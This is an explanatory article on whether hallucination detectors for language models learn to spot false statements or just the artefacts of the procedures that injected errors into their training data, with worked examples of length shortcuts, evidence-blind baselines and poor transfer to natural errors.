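# Do hallucination detectors learn falsehood or the procedure that generated their examples?

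## What is a hallucination detector, and where do its examples come from?

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly picking a likely next word. The text reads fluently even when it is wrong. A model may cite a court case that doesn't exist, give a date that is off by ten years, or summarize a document using a figure the document doesn't contain. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a second program that flags false or unsupported statements in model-written text.

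Building a hallucination detector requires labelled examples of right and wrong text. Wrong examples from ordinary use are hard to collect, so many developers make them by adding errors to correct text, then test the detector on more examples made the same way. A high score on such a test may mean that the detector has learned to separate false statements from true ones, or that it has learned to recognise traces of the process that added the errors. If it has learned only to recognise those traces, the score doesn't indicate how well it will detect errors that nobody planted.

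### Factuality and faithfulness

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sorts hallucinations into two kinds. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts, as when a model answers that Thomas Edison, rather than Alexander Graham Bell, invented the telephone. A faithfulness error conflicts with, or goes beyond, a text that the user supplied. In the survey's example, the text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the "mountain ranges of central Africa".

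A summary can be true but unfaithful to its source. If a summary of that Nile passage added that the river runs through Khartoum, the addition would be true but unfaithful, since the passage never mentions Khartoum. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that in one-sentence news summaries, over 90% of the additions that the article did not support were also wrong, so only a small share were true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites work that treated the source text itself as the "fact", which made "faithful" and "factual" mean the same thing.

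Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for errors that a model states without any sign of doubt. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it that way, although 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty. A reply such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1912" may therefore count as a hallucination in one dataset and not in another, and a detector learns whichever rule its labellers followed.

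### What a detector takes as input

A trained text classifier takes the source text and the statement and returns a score. Its developers start from an existing language model and train it on labelled pairs until its outputs match the labels. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early example, FactCC, which classifies summary sentences as consistent or inconsistent with a news article. Some classifiers are trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another. The detector's score is then one minus the probability that the source entails the statement.

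Developers can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose model to judge whether the source supports the statement. This works best with large models, so it is expensive at scale. *FaithLens* (2025) attributes the interest in small trained detectors to this expense, and the use of synthetic training data to efforts to make those detectors more capable.

Uncertainty measures use the behaviour of the model that wrote the text. The simplest is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each word piece it produced. A high value means the model gave its own wording a low probability. Semantic entropy requires several answers to the same question. A program groups the answers by meaning, estimates the probability *p* of each group, and computes −Σ *p* log *p*. If five answers all name Bell, the entropy is 0. If three name Bell and two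 name Edison, it is about 0.67 (with natural logarithms). Five answers that all name Edison also give 0, which is why *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) calls consistency only an indirect proxy for factual support.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model writes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors and groups them by the access they need. Black-box methods need only the text, gray-box methods need the word probabilities, and white-box methods such as probes need the internals, which sellers of closed models do not expose. In the paper's tests, more access raised the best scores, but not all scores.

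Classifiers and most probes need labelled errors for training. Judges and uncertainty measures don't, but their developers still need labelled errors to choose a cut-off and to test whether the method works.

### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors return a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. At a given threshold, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of errors the detector flags, and specificity is the share of correct texts it does not flag. A detector that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so this detector scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

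A detector can flag nearly every text it is given. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested detectors that run on a laptop. One of them used BERTScore, a measure of word-by-word similarity between two texts, and caught 99.1% of the bad summaries. But only 49.2% of the summaries it flagged were bad, and about half of all the summaries in the test set were bad.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct text, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The BERTScore detector had an AUROC of 0.469 on the summaries, no better than guessing.

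AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their size: if a detector gives a thousand statements an 80% probability of error, about 800 of them should contain one. Halving every score leaves AUROC exactly where it was and ruins the calibration. (Papers on detection also use "calibrate" for the mere choice of a threshold, as Faujdar and Kadvani do.)

For someone who has to act on a flag, the figure that matters most is usually the positive predictive value, or precision: the share of flagged texts that really contain an error. It depends on prevalence, the share of all texts that contain one:

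PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a detector run on 1,161 real peer reviews from a machine-learning conference. Annotators had identified 20 errors in these reviews, meaning claims by a reviewer that the paper under review did not support. The detector caught all 20, a sensitivity of 1, but also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, a specificity of 0.779. With a prevalence of 20/1,161, or 1.7%, the formula gives 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.221 × 0.983), which is about 0.07. Only 20 of roughly 272 flags were real errors, so an editor following up the flags would find nothing wrong about thirteen times out of fourteen.

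The same sensitivity and specificity on a test set with errors in half the texts would give a positive predictive value of 82%. Test sets of manufactured errors are often balanced in just this way, because whoever makes the errors also decides how many there are. (Twenty errors are also few to estimate a sensitivity from: a detector that misses one error in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.)

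### Why developers make their own errors

The direct way to get examples is to collect what models write and have people mark the mistakes. A natural error is a mistake that a model made in ordinary use and somebody found afterwards. For *HaluEval*, one of the best-known datasets in the field, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had people label 5,000 replies by ChatGPT. Three labellers judged each reply, and a majority found hallucinations in 977 of them, or 19.5%. Even this sample is skewed towards errors, because the researchers had put each question to ChatGPT three times and kept the questions on which its answers differed most, where errors are more likely.

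Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, say they did not collect natural errors for their dataset, HaluCheck, because such errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and costly to label. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, paid about 20 cents for each human-labelled example and less than one cent for each generated one. Reliable labels are also hard to get. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing, but the workers disagreed too often, so the researchers labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves.

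Labels also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues tested one detector, a prompted GPT-3.5, on four datasets of model output published between 2020 and late 2023. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.78 on the oldest dataset to 0.13 on the newest. Better models don't explain the whole drop, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Still, a developer who paid for labels in 2020 could hardly rely on them three years later.

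### Recipes for injected errors

An injected error is one that a rule, a person or a prompted model puts into a text on purpose. Its location is known from the start, so no one has to label it afterwards. Three methods produce much of the data.

The oldest method uses rules. To make incorrect examples for training FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues took single sentences from news articles and had software replace a name or number with another from the same article, swap one pronoun for another, or add or remove a "not". For the correct class, they used the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. They also duplicated or deleted random words in both classes to imitate the clumsy output of summarisers at the time. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) notes that such methods assume the corrupted sentences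 are useful stand-ins for the errors of real summarisers.

A newer method is to ask a language model for a wrong answer. Li and colleagues used it to make the larger part of HaluEval, 30,000 examples divided equally between question answering, dialogue and summarisation. They started with datasets that already had correct answers. For question answering, they gave ChatGPT a passage, a question and the right answer, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt described four ways to go wrong: contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or draw a conclusion that the passage does not allow. It also included worked examples, such as "U.S. Highway 70" where the right answer was "U.S. Highway 60". ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers per question, one after receiving the full prompt at once and one after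 receiving the instructions piece by piece in conversation.

Li and colleagues then filtered the wrong answers by showing ChatGPT both and asking it to choose the best and correct one. Neither was correct, so ChatGPT would tend to choose the more plausible one, and its choice went into the dataset. The right answers came from the older datasets, while ChatGPT wrote all the wrong ones. The prompt allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, which is a lot when many right answers are only a word or two long.

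The third recipe has a model alter a small part of a correct text. For HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues told several models to change chosen spans in encyclopedia passages and question-answering texts by attaching a fact to the wrong person or place, changing a number, or inventing a detail. They asked for three grades of error, from obvious to subtle, and kept only the examples that several models scored highly. A prompt can also include the old rules. *PlainQAFact* (2025), a project on plain-language medical summaries, prompts a model to swap numbers, entities and verbs, and gives the change from "59 million people" to "64 million people" as an example.

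| Recipe | Correct text | Altered text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux | Kryściński and colleagues |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien | Kryściński and colleagues |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife | Kryściński and colleagues |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted | Kryściński and colleagues |
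| Wrong answer to order | Conservative | Labour Party | Li and colleagues |
| Subtle alteration | Professor at Queen's University | Professor at McGill University | Qiu and colleagues |

The program replaced the football coach with "Bordeaux" because it kept people, places and institutions in one group and picked a replacement at random. Readers can spot that error without the article, but they would need it to catch the change from Queen's to McGill, which leaves an ordinary sentence.

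Zhang and colleagues varied the third recipe in two ways. They started from a chatbot's replies instead of human writing, and they had GPT-4 rewrite each reply twice, once to introduce a hallucination and once to make it faithful. The second rewrite was meant to be a truth-preserving edit, a change that comes from the same procedure as the injected error but leaves the statement true. When people checked the rewrites of 100 replies, they found that only 51% of those meant to be faithful actually were, so nearly half of the "correct" examples had the wrong label. Of the rewrites meant to contain a hallucination, only 5% turned out to be faithful.

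Belikova and Rykov use the term "semi-natural" for errors that fall between natural and injected ones. The developer sets up conditions in which a model is likely to fail, for instance by withholding the document it needs, and the model then makes the mistake on its own. The mistakes are genuine, but the mix of mistakes depends on the conditions the developer chose.

### The random split

Researchers usually shuffle the labelled examples and put most of them in a training set, some in a validation set for choosing thresholds and settings, and the rest in a test set held back until the end. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues split each dataset 60/20/20, with the same proportion of errors in each part. Faujdar and Kadvani drew 3,000 examples per task from HaluEval and used 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

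The split is meant to expose memorisation, since a detector that had only stored its training examples would fail on new ones. But the shuffle happens after the generation procedure, which includes the source texts, the generator model, the prompt, the error types, the filters and the labelling rule. Shuffling spreads the resulting examples evenly over all the parts. Training and test examples are therefore draws from the same distribution, which the procedure defines, and the test score estimates performance on further draws from it.

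Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of the injected errors and 10% of the correct texts because the generator model tends to produce it. Apart from sampling noise, those rates are the same in the training and test sets. A detector that flagged only the texts containing the phrase would have a sensitivity of 0.6, a specificity of 0.9 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on the test set. If the phrase were equally common in natural errors and correct texts, the detector's balanced accuracy at telling those apart would be 0.5. A shortcut is a feature like this one, which predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on whether the statement is true.

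Removing duplicates between the training and test sets does not stop a detector from learning how the examples were made. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 5,000 pairs from HaluCheck and checked that none of them overlapped with the test set. But the same instructions, error types and filters produced both sets, so this is a shared-procedure test. The fine-tuned models could learn any habit of the models that wrote the errors and score better on the test set because of it.

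## How can a detector score well without checking any facts?

On a shared-procedure test, a detector of false statements and a detector of the error-writing procedure would flag exactly the same texts. Let F mean "the statement is false" and G mean "the error-writing procedure produced it". In a dataset of injected errors, the procedure produced every false text and none of the true ones, so F and G hold for the same examples. Sensitivity to falsehood, P(flag | F), equals sensitivity to the procedure, P(flag | G), because both are averages over the same texts. Specificity and AUROC are also the same whether the detector is scored against F or G.

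Crossing F with G gives four kinds of text:

| | The procedure produced it (G) | The procedure did not produce it (not G) |
|---|---|---|
| **False (F)** | Injected error: in the dataset | Natural error: **empty** |
| **True (not F)** | Truth-preserving edit: **empty** | Untouched correct text: in the dataset |

Because two cells are empty, F and G always vary together, which statisticians call perfect confounding. No analysis of the data can determine which of them a score reflects, and more examples from the same procedure would fall in the same two cells. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) concludes that the usual 80/20 split also cannot expose shortcuts in fake-news and sarcasm detection.

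In ordinary use nobody injects errors, so every text belongs in the right-hand column. The detector has to separate natural errors from correct texts, but of these two kinds, its training set contained only correct texts. A perfect detector of G would flag nothing, so its balanced accuracy would fall from 1.0 on the test to 0.5 in use.

F and G differ slightly when the procedure fails. The label then usually matches G, because developers assign it from the instruction they gave without checking the result. For example, nearly half of the GPT-4 rewrites that Zhang and colleagues intended to be faithful were unfaithful. Measured against the intended labels, a perfect detector of unfaithful text would have a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.51 and a balanced accuracy of 0.73. A detector that recognised which instruction GPT-4 had been given would score 1.0.

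### A rule that only measures length

A detector can use answer length as a shortcut in the question-answering part of HaluEval. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, considered the dataset for their own benchmark but rejected it after measuring the answers. The injected answers averaged 66 characters and the clean ones 14. About length more generally, 90% of the clean answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the injected ones.

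A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more uses neither the question nor the passage. It still catches 95% of the injected errors and passes 90% of the clean answers, for a balanced accuracy of 92.5%.

The prompt limited ChatGPT to about five extra words, but it often wrote a whole sentence where the right answer was a name, a date or a short phrase. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that the wrong answers averaged 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3.

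Someone reading a few examples could easily miss this pattern. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the wrong answer, "Labour Party", and the right answer, "Conservative", both have 12 characters. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that people judge examples one at a time, while patterns of this kind appear only across the whole dataset.

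Now suppose that a chatbot's correct and wrong answers are equally long, with 95% of each group at 25 characters or more. The rule would flag 95% of each group, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Friel and Sanyal likewise expected that success on HaluEval's answers would not carry over to natural errors.

Wrong answers do tend to be longer in ordinary output, so that supposition is somewhat too harsh. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) collected answers from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three question-answering datasets. Answer length alone predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73. Some of this may come from refusals, which the study counted as hallucinations and which are probably wordier than a bare name or date. Even if none of it does, the length signal in ordinary output is much weaker than the one in HaluEval, where Namjoo and colleagues reached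 an AUROC of 0.973 with six surface features of the answer, and only 0.544 once they removed the features related to length.

The flaw also carries over to other datasets. HaluBench, a later benchmark, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples, with their original labels, from HaluEval's question-answering part. Namjoo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.971 on those examples.

### Other shortcuts

Length is the easiest shortcut to measure, but a detector can also use writing style. HaluEval contrasts ChatGPT's text with human text, and simple features can be enough to tell them apart. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) gave a simple classifier 27 features, such as sentence length and the rates of punctuation marks, digits, capitals and line breaks. Without access to the words, the classifier separated machine text from human text with an F1, averaged over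 the two classes, of 0.833 to 0.997 depending on the benchmark. A real difference in writing style is legitimate evidence that a machine wrote the text, but it is a shortcut for a hallucination detector, because in use a language model has written everything the detector receives, true or false.

Having a model write both classes removes that contrast, but each model still has its own style. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, warn that a detector can exploit any marked difference in length or tone between the classes during training. They made injected errors with six different models. Their detectors averaged an F1 of 0.938 on errors from the model that had supplied the training errors, and 0.846 on errors from the other models, although the source dialogues and the requested kinds of error had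 not changed. So part of what the detectors had learned belonged to one model's way of writing errors. (Errors outnumbered correct replies three to one in these datasets. At that ratio, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.86 on the error class, so neither figure is as impressive as it looks.)

Editing can also leave clues in the grammar. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) studied a dataset in which a program had replaced one word of a sentence, and the task was to tell whether the new sentence followed from the old one. A good replacement turned "That is the way the system works" into "That is the way the framework works". A bad one produced "That is the road the system works". The researchers trained a classifier on the new sentences alone. In samples of its correct decisions, 88% of the accepted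 sentences were grammatical, compared with 20% of the rejected ones. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting broken grammar. The football coach called "Bordeaux" in the FactCC data is a similar clue.

When a language model makes a natural error, it usually picks words to which it gave a fairly high probability. When a program or a second model swaps a name, the edited sentence can still be grammatical, but the new word may be one that the first model would hardly ever have written. A detector based on perplexity could therefore catch the swap and miss the model's own mistakes.

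A detector can also score well on natural errors by picking up improbable wording. SummEval is a set of news summaries by 24 older models, with human ratings of how well each summary agrees with its article. Friel and Sanyal found that plain perplexity tracked those ratings about as well as purpose-built methods, with a rank correlation of 0.458 against 0.427 for their own method. They traced this to a few very weak models that wrote many of the badly rated summaries and produced text close to gibberish. GPTScore, which relies on perplexity, did equally well on SummEval, but its AUROC averaged only 0.524 on Friel and Sanyal's own benchmark, which uses answers from newer models.

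The last kind of shortcut is a correct answer that leaks into the input. In the worked example in HaluEval's prompt, the question is which highway gives access to a certain road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The passage contains the exact text of the right answer, "U.S. Highway 60", but not the injected answer, "U.S. Highway 70". A program that only checked whether an answer occurs in the passage would classify both answers correctly.

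Searching the passage for the answer has some value as a test of faithfulness, but it is much weaker than checking the claim. According to the same passage, the town of Morehead also lies on Interstate 64. If a chatbot had made the natural mistake of answering "Interstate 64", the program would have passed it. The program would also have flagged "Highway number 60", which is correct.

### Evidence-blind baselines

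Researchers in natural language inference encountered this problem years before hallucination detection became a field. They train classifiers to predict whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, the first large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences about it: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

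Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. Judging whether a sentence follows from a caption requires the caption, so the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common class, but it was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for guessing.

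To contradict a caption, many workers wrote that nobody was there or that the person was asleep. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in hypotheses, all in contradictions. Sentences that might be true tended to be long, because workers made them by adding a reason or a purpose. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions. The guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs that a sentence was labeled true. Prompts that ask a model to inject errors also contain worked examples, and the model may copy those just as readily.

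Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test, a hypothesis-only baseline, on ten datasets and beat the majority class on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, the two datasets in which people wrote the hypotheses on request. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well when language models wrote the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so text from different models may contain similar patterns.

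An evidence-blind baseline estimates how well a classifier can guess the labels in a hallucination dataset from the statement alone, without the source text or the question. It applies a general procedure described by Feng and colleagues: choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new classifier from scratch on the cut training examples, and test it on the cut test examples.

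Namjoo and colleagues used a very plain version. Their six features are the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words such as "probably", the number of words, the average word length and the variety of the vocabulary. They ran the same test on 14 existing benchmarks, including these:

| Dataset | Where the false texts came from | AUROC from six surface features |
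|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | ChatGPT, told to write a wrong answer | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | A model, told to write a wrong medical answer | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | People, who wrote down common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| SelfCheckGPT | A model's own errors in short biographies | 0.580 |

The two datasets of machine-written injected errors leak the most label information. Length explains only part of the leak in MedHallu, where word count alone scores 0.710. The figure for natural errors is much lower, but it comes from only one dataset, so the comparison is weak.

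A blind classifier can score well on a dataset that isn't faulty if it has learned something true about the world. In one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Such knowledge is a bigger problem when the blind classifier is a large language model, which may have learned that Bell invented the telephone. Namjoo and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model that reached 83% on TruthfulQA from the answer options alone, against 69% for their six features. The extra 14 points could come from knowledge, subtler surface clues, or both. An evidence-blind baseline, such as a word count, therefore has to do without outside knowledge as well as the source text.

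A low score also doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. Six features may be too few to reveal a shortcut. On SNLI they give an AUROC of only 0.591, even though the words of the hypothesis reveal much about the label. Some shortcuts are also undetectable to any classifier that receives only part of the input. Feng and colleagues built an artificial example by putting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. A in the premise meant entailment when paired with B in the hypothesis, contradiction with F, and neutral with D. Each code word occurred equally often with all three labels, so a classifier that received only one sentence could do no better than chance, while one that received both could score 100% without understanding either.

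They found a milder case in real data. A hypothesis-only classifier got 70.1% on SNLI. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the new classifier solved about 15% of the examples that the first had failed. One was "The young boy is crying", where the added noun was "camera". In the training captions, children near cameras were usually smiling, so "camera" plus "crying" suggested a contradiction. The highway example in HaluEval has the same structure, because no answer-only baseline can detect whether the answer occurs in the passage.

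### Do detectors use the shortcuts?

A detector may not rely on a shortcut even when one is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on SNLI with premises included, then collected test examples that a simpler classifier could solve from either the hypothesis alone or word patterns. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

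A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer and got nearly all of these wrong. RoBERTa was right in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change and in 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. The model clearly used the premise, though less reliably than its ordinary test score would lead one to expect. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong blind baseline is a reason to suspect that a model ignores the premise, but doesn't prove that it does.

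Gururangan and colleagues had concluded, more pessimistically, that full models rely heavily on the giveaways. They split the SNLI test set into examples their blind classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. But the second group may be harder for other reasons too, and a model that used only the giveaways could not have reached 72.7% on it. Both experiments are consistent with a model that uses both the giveaways and the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the premise-changing test on more tasks and found that reliance on partial input varied with the task and the data.

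Truthfulness classifiers vary in the same way. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine of them on TruthfulQA, where true answers contain more negations than false ones. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations and hedges and the true answer was a bare statement. One false answer began "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer in 27% of these pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance, but in 63% of pairs that weren't designed this way. A classifier built on another model scored about 64% on both sets.

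The reversed sentences are convoluted, which alone might confuse a classifier. To control for this, the researchers retrained all nine classifiers on a smaller version of TruthfulQA, without the pairs that leaked most. On the same 131 pairs, five of the nine then improved by a statistically significant margin, and the Llama classifier rose to 45%. Retraining on random subsets of the same size gave those five no such gain. At least these five classifiers had therefore relied partly on surface features.

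Li and colleagues prompted a range of language models to spot the wrong answers in HaluEval's question-answering part. ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time and the best model, Claude 2, 69.8%. Judging by length would have scored above 90%, so the models clearly weren't doing that. They had not been trained on the dataset, and nothing told them that long answers were the wrong ones. A classifier trained on HaluEval, by contrast, gets that information from the labels. Namjoo and colleagues could classify 94.4% of the answers correctly from surface features, so a classifier that learned only those features would be penalised on fewer than 6% of its training examples.

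## What happens when detectors trained on injected errors meet natural ones?

Testing a detector on natural errors can help to show whether it learned falsehood or the procedure that generated its training examples, which a test on examples from the same procedure can't show. If the detector learned falsehood, its score should hold on natural errors, but if it learned the procedure, its score should fall towards chance. Several research groups have run both tests on the same detector, and the score usually fell on natural errors, sometimes slightly and sometimes almost to chance. The size of the fall doesn't measure shortcut learning directly, because natural errors can also be harder to find, rarer or less reliably labelled.

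### News summaries

Tanya Goyal and Greg Durrett ran an early comparison on two collections of news summaries in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021). CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the wording of the article. Each XSum summary condenses a whole BBC article into one sentence, so a summariser must rephrase and combine facts from distant paragraphs.

Goyal and Durrett generated errors for their training data in two ways. The first followed the rules of Kryściński and colleagues, such as swapping names, numbers and pronouns. The second used a model that writes and ranks paraphrases. They took its tenth-best paraphrase of each reference summary, assuming that low-ranked paraphrases contain more errors, and labelled new information in it as unsupported. They hoped that these errors would look more like a real summariser's mistakes.

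They fine-tuned three detectors built on ELECTRA, a small language model, using training sets of 40,000 to 50,000 examples each. One detector classified each summary as a whole. The other two checked every grammatical link between two words, such as the link between "games" and "arrested", and rejected a summary if any link lacked support in the article. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy for each training set.

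| Summaries | Training errors | Held-out injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Rules | 94.8–96.4% | 72.3–76.7% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Low-ranked paraphrases | 91.2–97.8% | 64.4–72.1% |
| XSum | Rules | 94.3–96.1% | 50.9–53.6% |
| XSum | Low-ranked paraphrases | 95.9–97.9% | 51.6–54.2% |

The natural errors came from 503 CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 500 XSum summaries that people had labelled for earlier studies. On XSum, the detectors barely beat chance. Detectors trained on the paraphrases, which were supposed to be realistic, did no better on XSum than those trained on the rule-based errors, and did worse on CNN/Daily Mail.

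As training continued, accuracy on held-out injected CNN/Daily Mail errors rose steadily, while accuracy on natural errors rose and fell from one saved version of the detector to the next. A developer who had only injected errors to test on could not have told which version to keep.

Detectors of this kind could find many of the errors in the XSum test after training on similar ones. When Goyal and Durrett trained the same three designs on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries, the best scored 78.7% on the same 500 test summaries, and the others scored 65.6% and 70.9%.

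But those 2,000 summaries came from the same collection as the test set, with the same summarisers and labelling rule, so the 78.7% score may not carry over to other collections either. On CNN/Daily Mail, the best detector trained on XSum's human labels scored only 55.9%, while a detector trained on rule-based errors made from CNN/Daily Mail's own summaries scored 76.7%. In that comparison, training on the same kind of text as the test set helped more than training on natural errors.

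Changing only the summariser mattered much less. For each of four XSum summarisers, Goyal and Durrett trained one detector with some of its summaries and another without any. The two detectors' accuracy differed by less than three points each time, and for three of the four summarisers, the detector trained without its summaries was more accurate. All four summarisers were trained on XSum, which may have made their summaries similar.

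### Different kinds of mistakes

To find out why transfer was so poor, Goyal and Durrett sorted errors by hand. They went through 100 XSum summaries by the model BART, 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries by ten models, and samples of the injected errors. They recorded whether each error concerned a name or number, an event, another noun phrase, or something else, such as garbled grammar. They also recorded whether each one misused information in the article or added new information.

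One of their examples contains both kinds of error. The article is about a court case over the iPad and mentions Paul Anastassiou, a lawyer for Apple, and Telstra, a network operator. The faulty summary says that "Paul Telstra" held a press conference. The name combines two entities from the article, and the press conference is invented.

About 60% of BART's errors on XSum added new information. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of the summaries contained an error, and most of those errors misdescribed an event because the summariser had shortened or merged sentences. One summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there.

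The rules rarely produce either kind. Swapping a name doesn't add a made-up press conference, and almost the only event errors the rules made were pronoun swaps. The detector's training data therefore contained few examples of the mistakes it later had to find. The proportions are rough, since the two researchers agreed on which words were wrong only 74% of the time.

XSum also has a problem unrelated to the injected errors. The rule-based recipe treats XSum's reference summaries as correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier finding that about 75% of them contain unsupported or false material. Many of the "correct" training examples may therefore have contained the same kind of additions that the detector should later flag. A detector that learned to accept them would score near chance on natural errors even if it had learned no shortcut.

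Injecting the same kinds of error that occur naturally may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct mistakes in their own working by training them on injected mistakes. For each of 100 multiplication attempts in which a model had gone wrong, the researchers drew 10,000 injected errors at the point of the mistake. These included nearly all of the model's own errors at least once, yet the training failed. The parallel with detectors is loose, because correcting one's own working is a different task from detecting errors in finished text.

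### Lynx, and a prompt on both sides of the split

Large language models are much better than ELECTRA at understanding text, so we might expect them to learn more than the surface features of injected errors. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, to judge whether an answer is faithful to a document. They published the resulting detector, Lynx, with the benchmark HaluBench.

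GPT-4o generated the wrong answers in the training data and in four of HaluBench's six parts. It received a question, the right answer and the supporting text, with instructions to change the answer subtly so that it would be wrong but still look valid. Each of those four parts has 500 wrong and 500 right answers. The fifth part is HaluEval's question-answering data. The sixth is 900 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written text in which people marked the natural errors, and 160 of those answers contain an error.

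The training set had 2,400 examples, 600 each from DROP (reading questions that often need counting or arithmetic), CovidQA, PubMedQA and RAGTruth. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for every label, and for injected errors its prompt included the change that had made the answer wrong. Lynx learned to produce the explanation and then the verdict.

Ravi and colleagues also tested the original Llama models with the same evaluation prompt, which makes it possible to work out what the training changed. These are the accuracies of the larger model:

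| Test set | Errors made by | Source in training set? | Llama 3 70B | Lynx 70B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Same GPT-4o prompt | Yes | 69.4% | 86.4% | +17.0 |
| CovidQA | Same GPT-4o prompt | Yes | 85.0% | 97.5% | +12.5 |
| FinanceBench | Same GPT-4o prompt | No | 72.7% | 81.4% | +8.7 |
| PubMedQA | Same GPT-4o prompt | Yes | 82.6% | 90.4% | +7.8 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, with other prompts | No | 87.0% | 88.4% | +1.4 |
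| RAGTruth | Models in ordinary use | Yes | 83.8% | 80.2% | −3.6 |

The gains follow the prompt used to generate the errors more closely than the source of the text. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points on FinanceBench, which was absent from training but whose errors came from the same prompt. It fell on RAGTruth's natural errors, even though RAGTruth was in the training set. The smaller model shows a similar pattern, with gains of 14.5 to 21.1 points on the four sets made with the prompt, 2.6 on HaluEval and none on RAGTruth.

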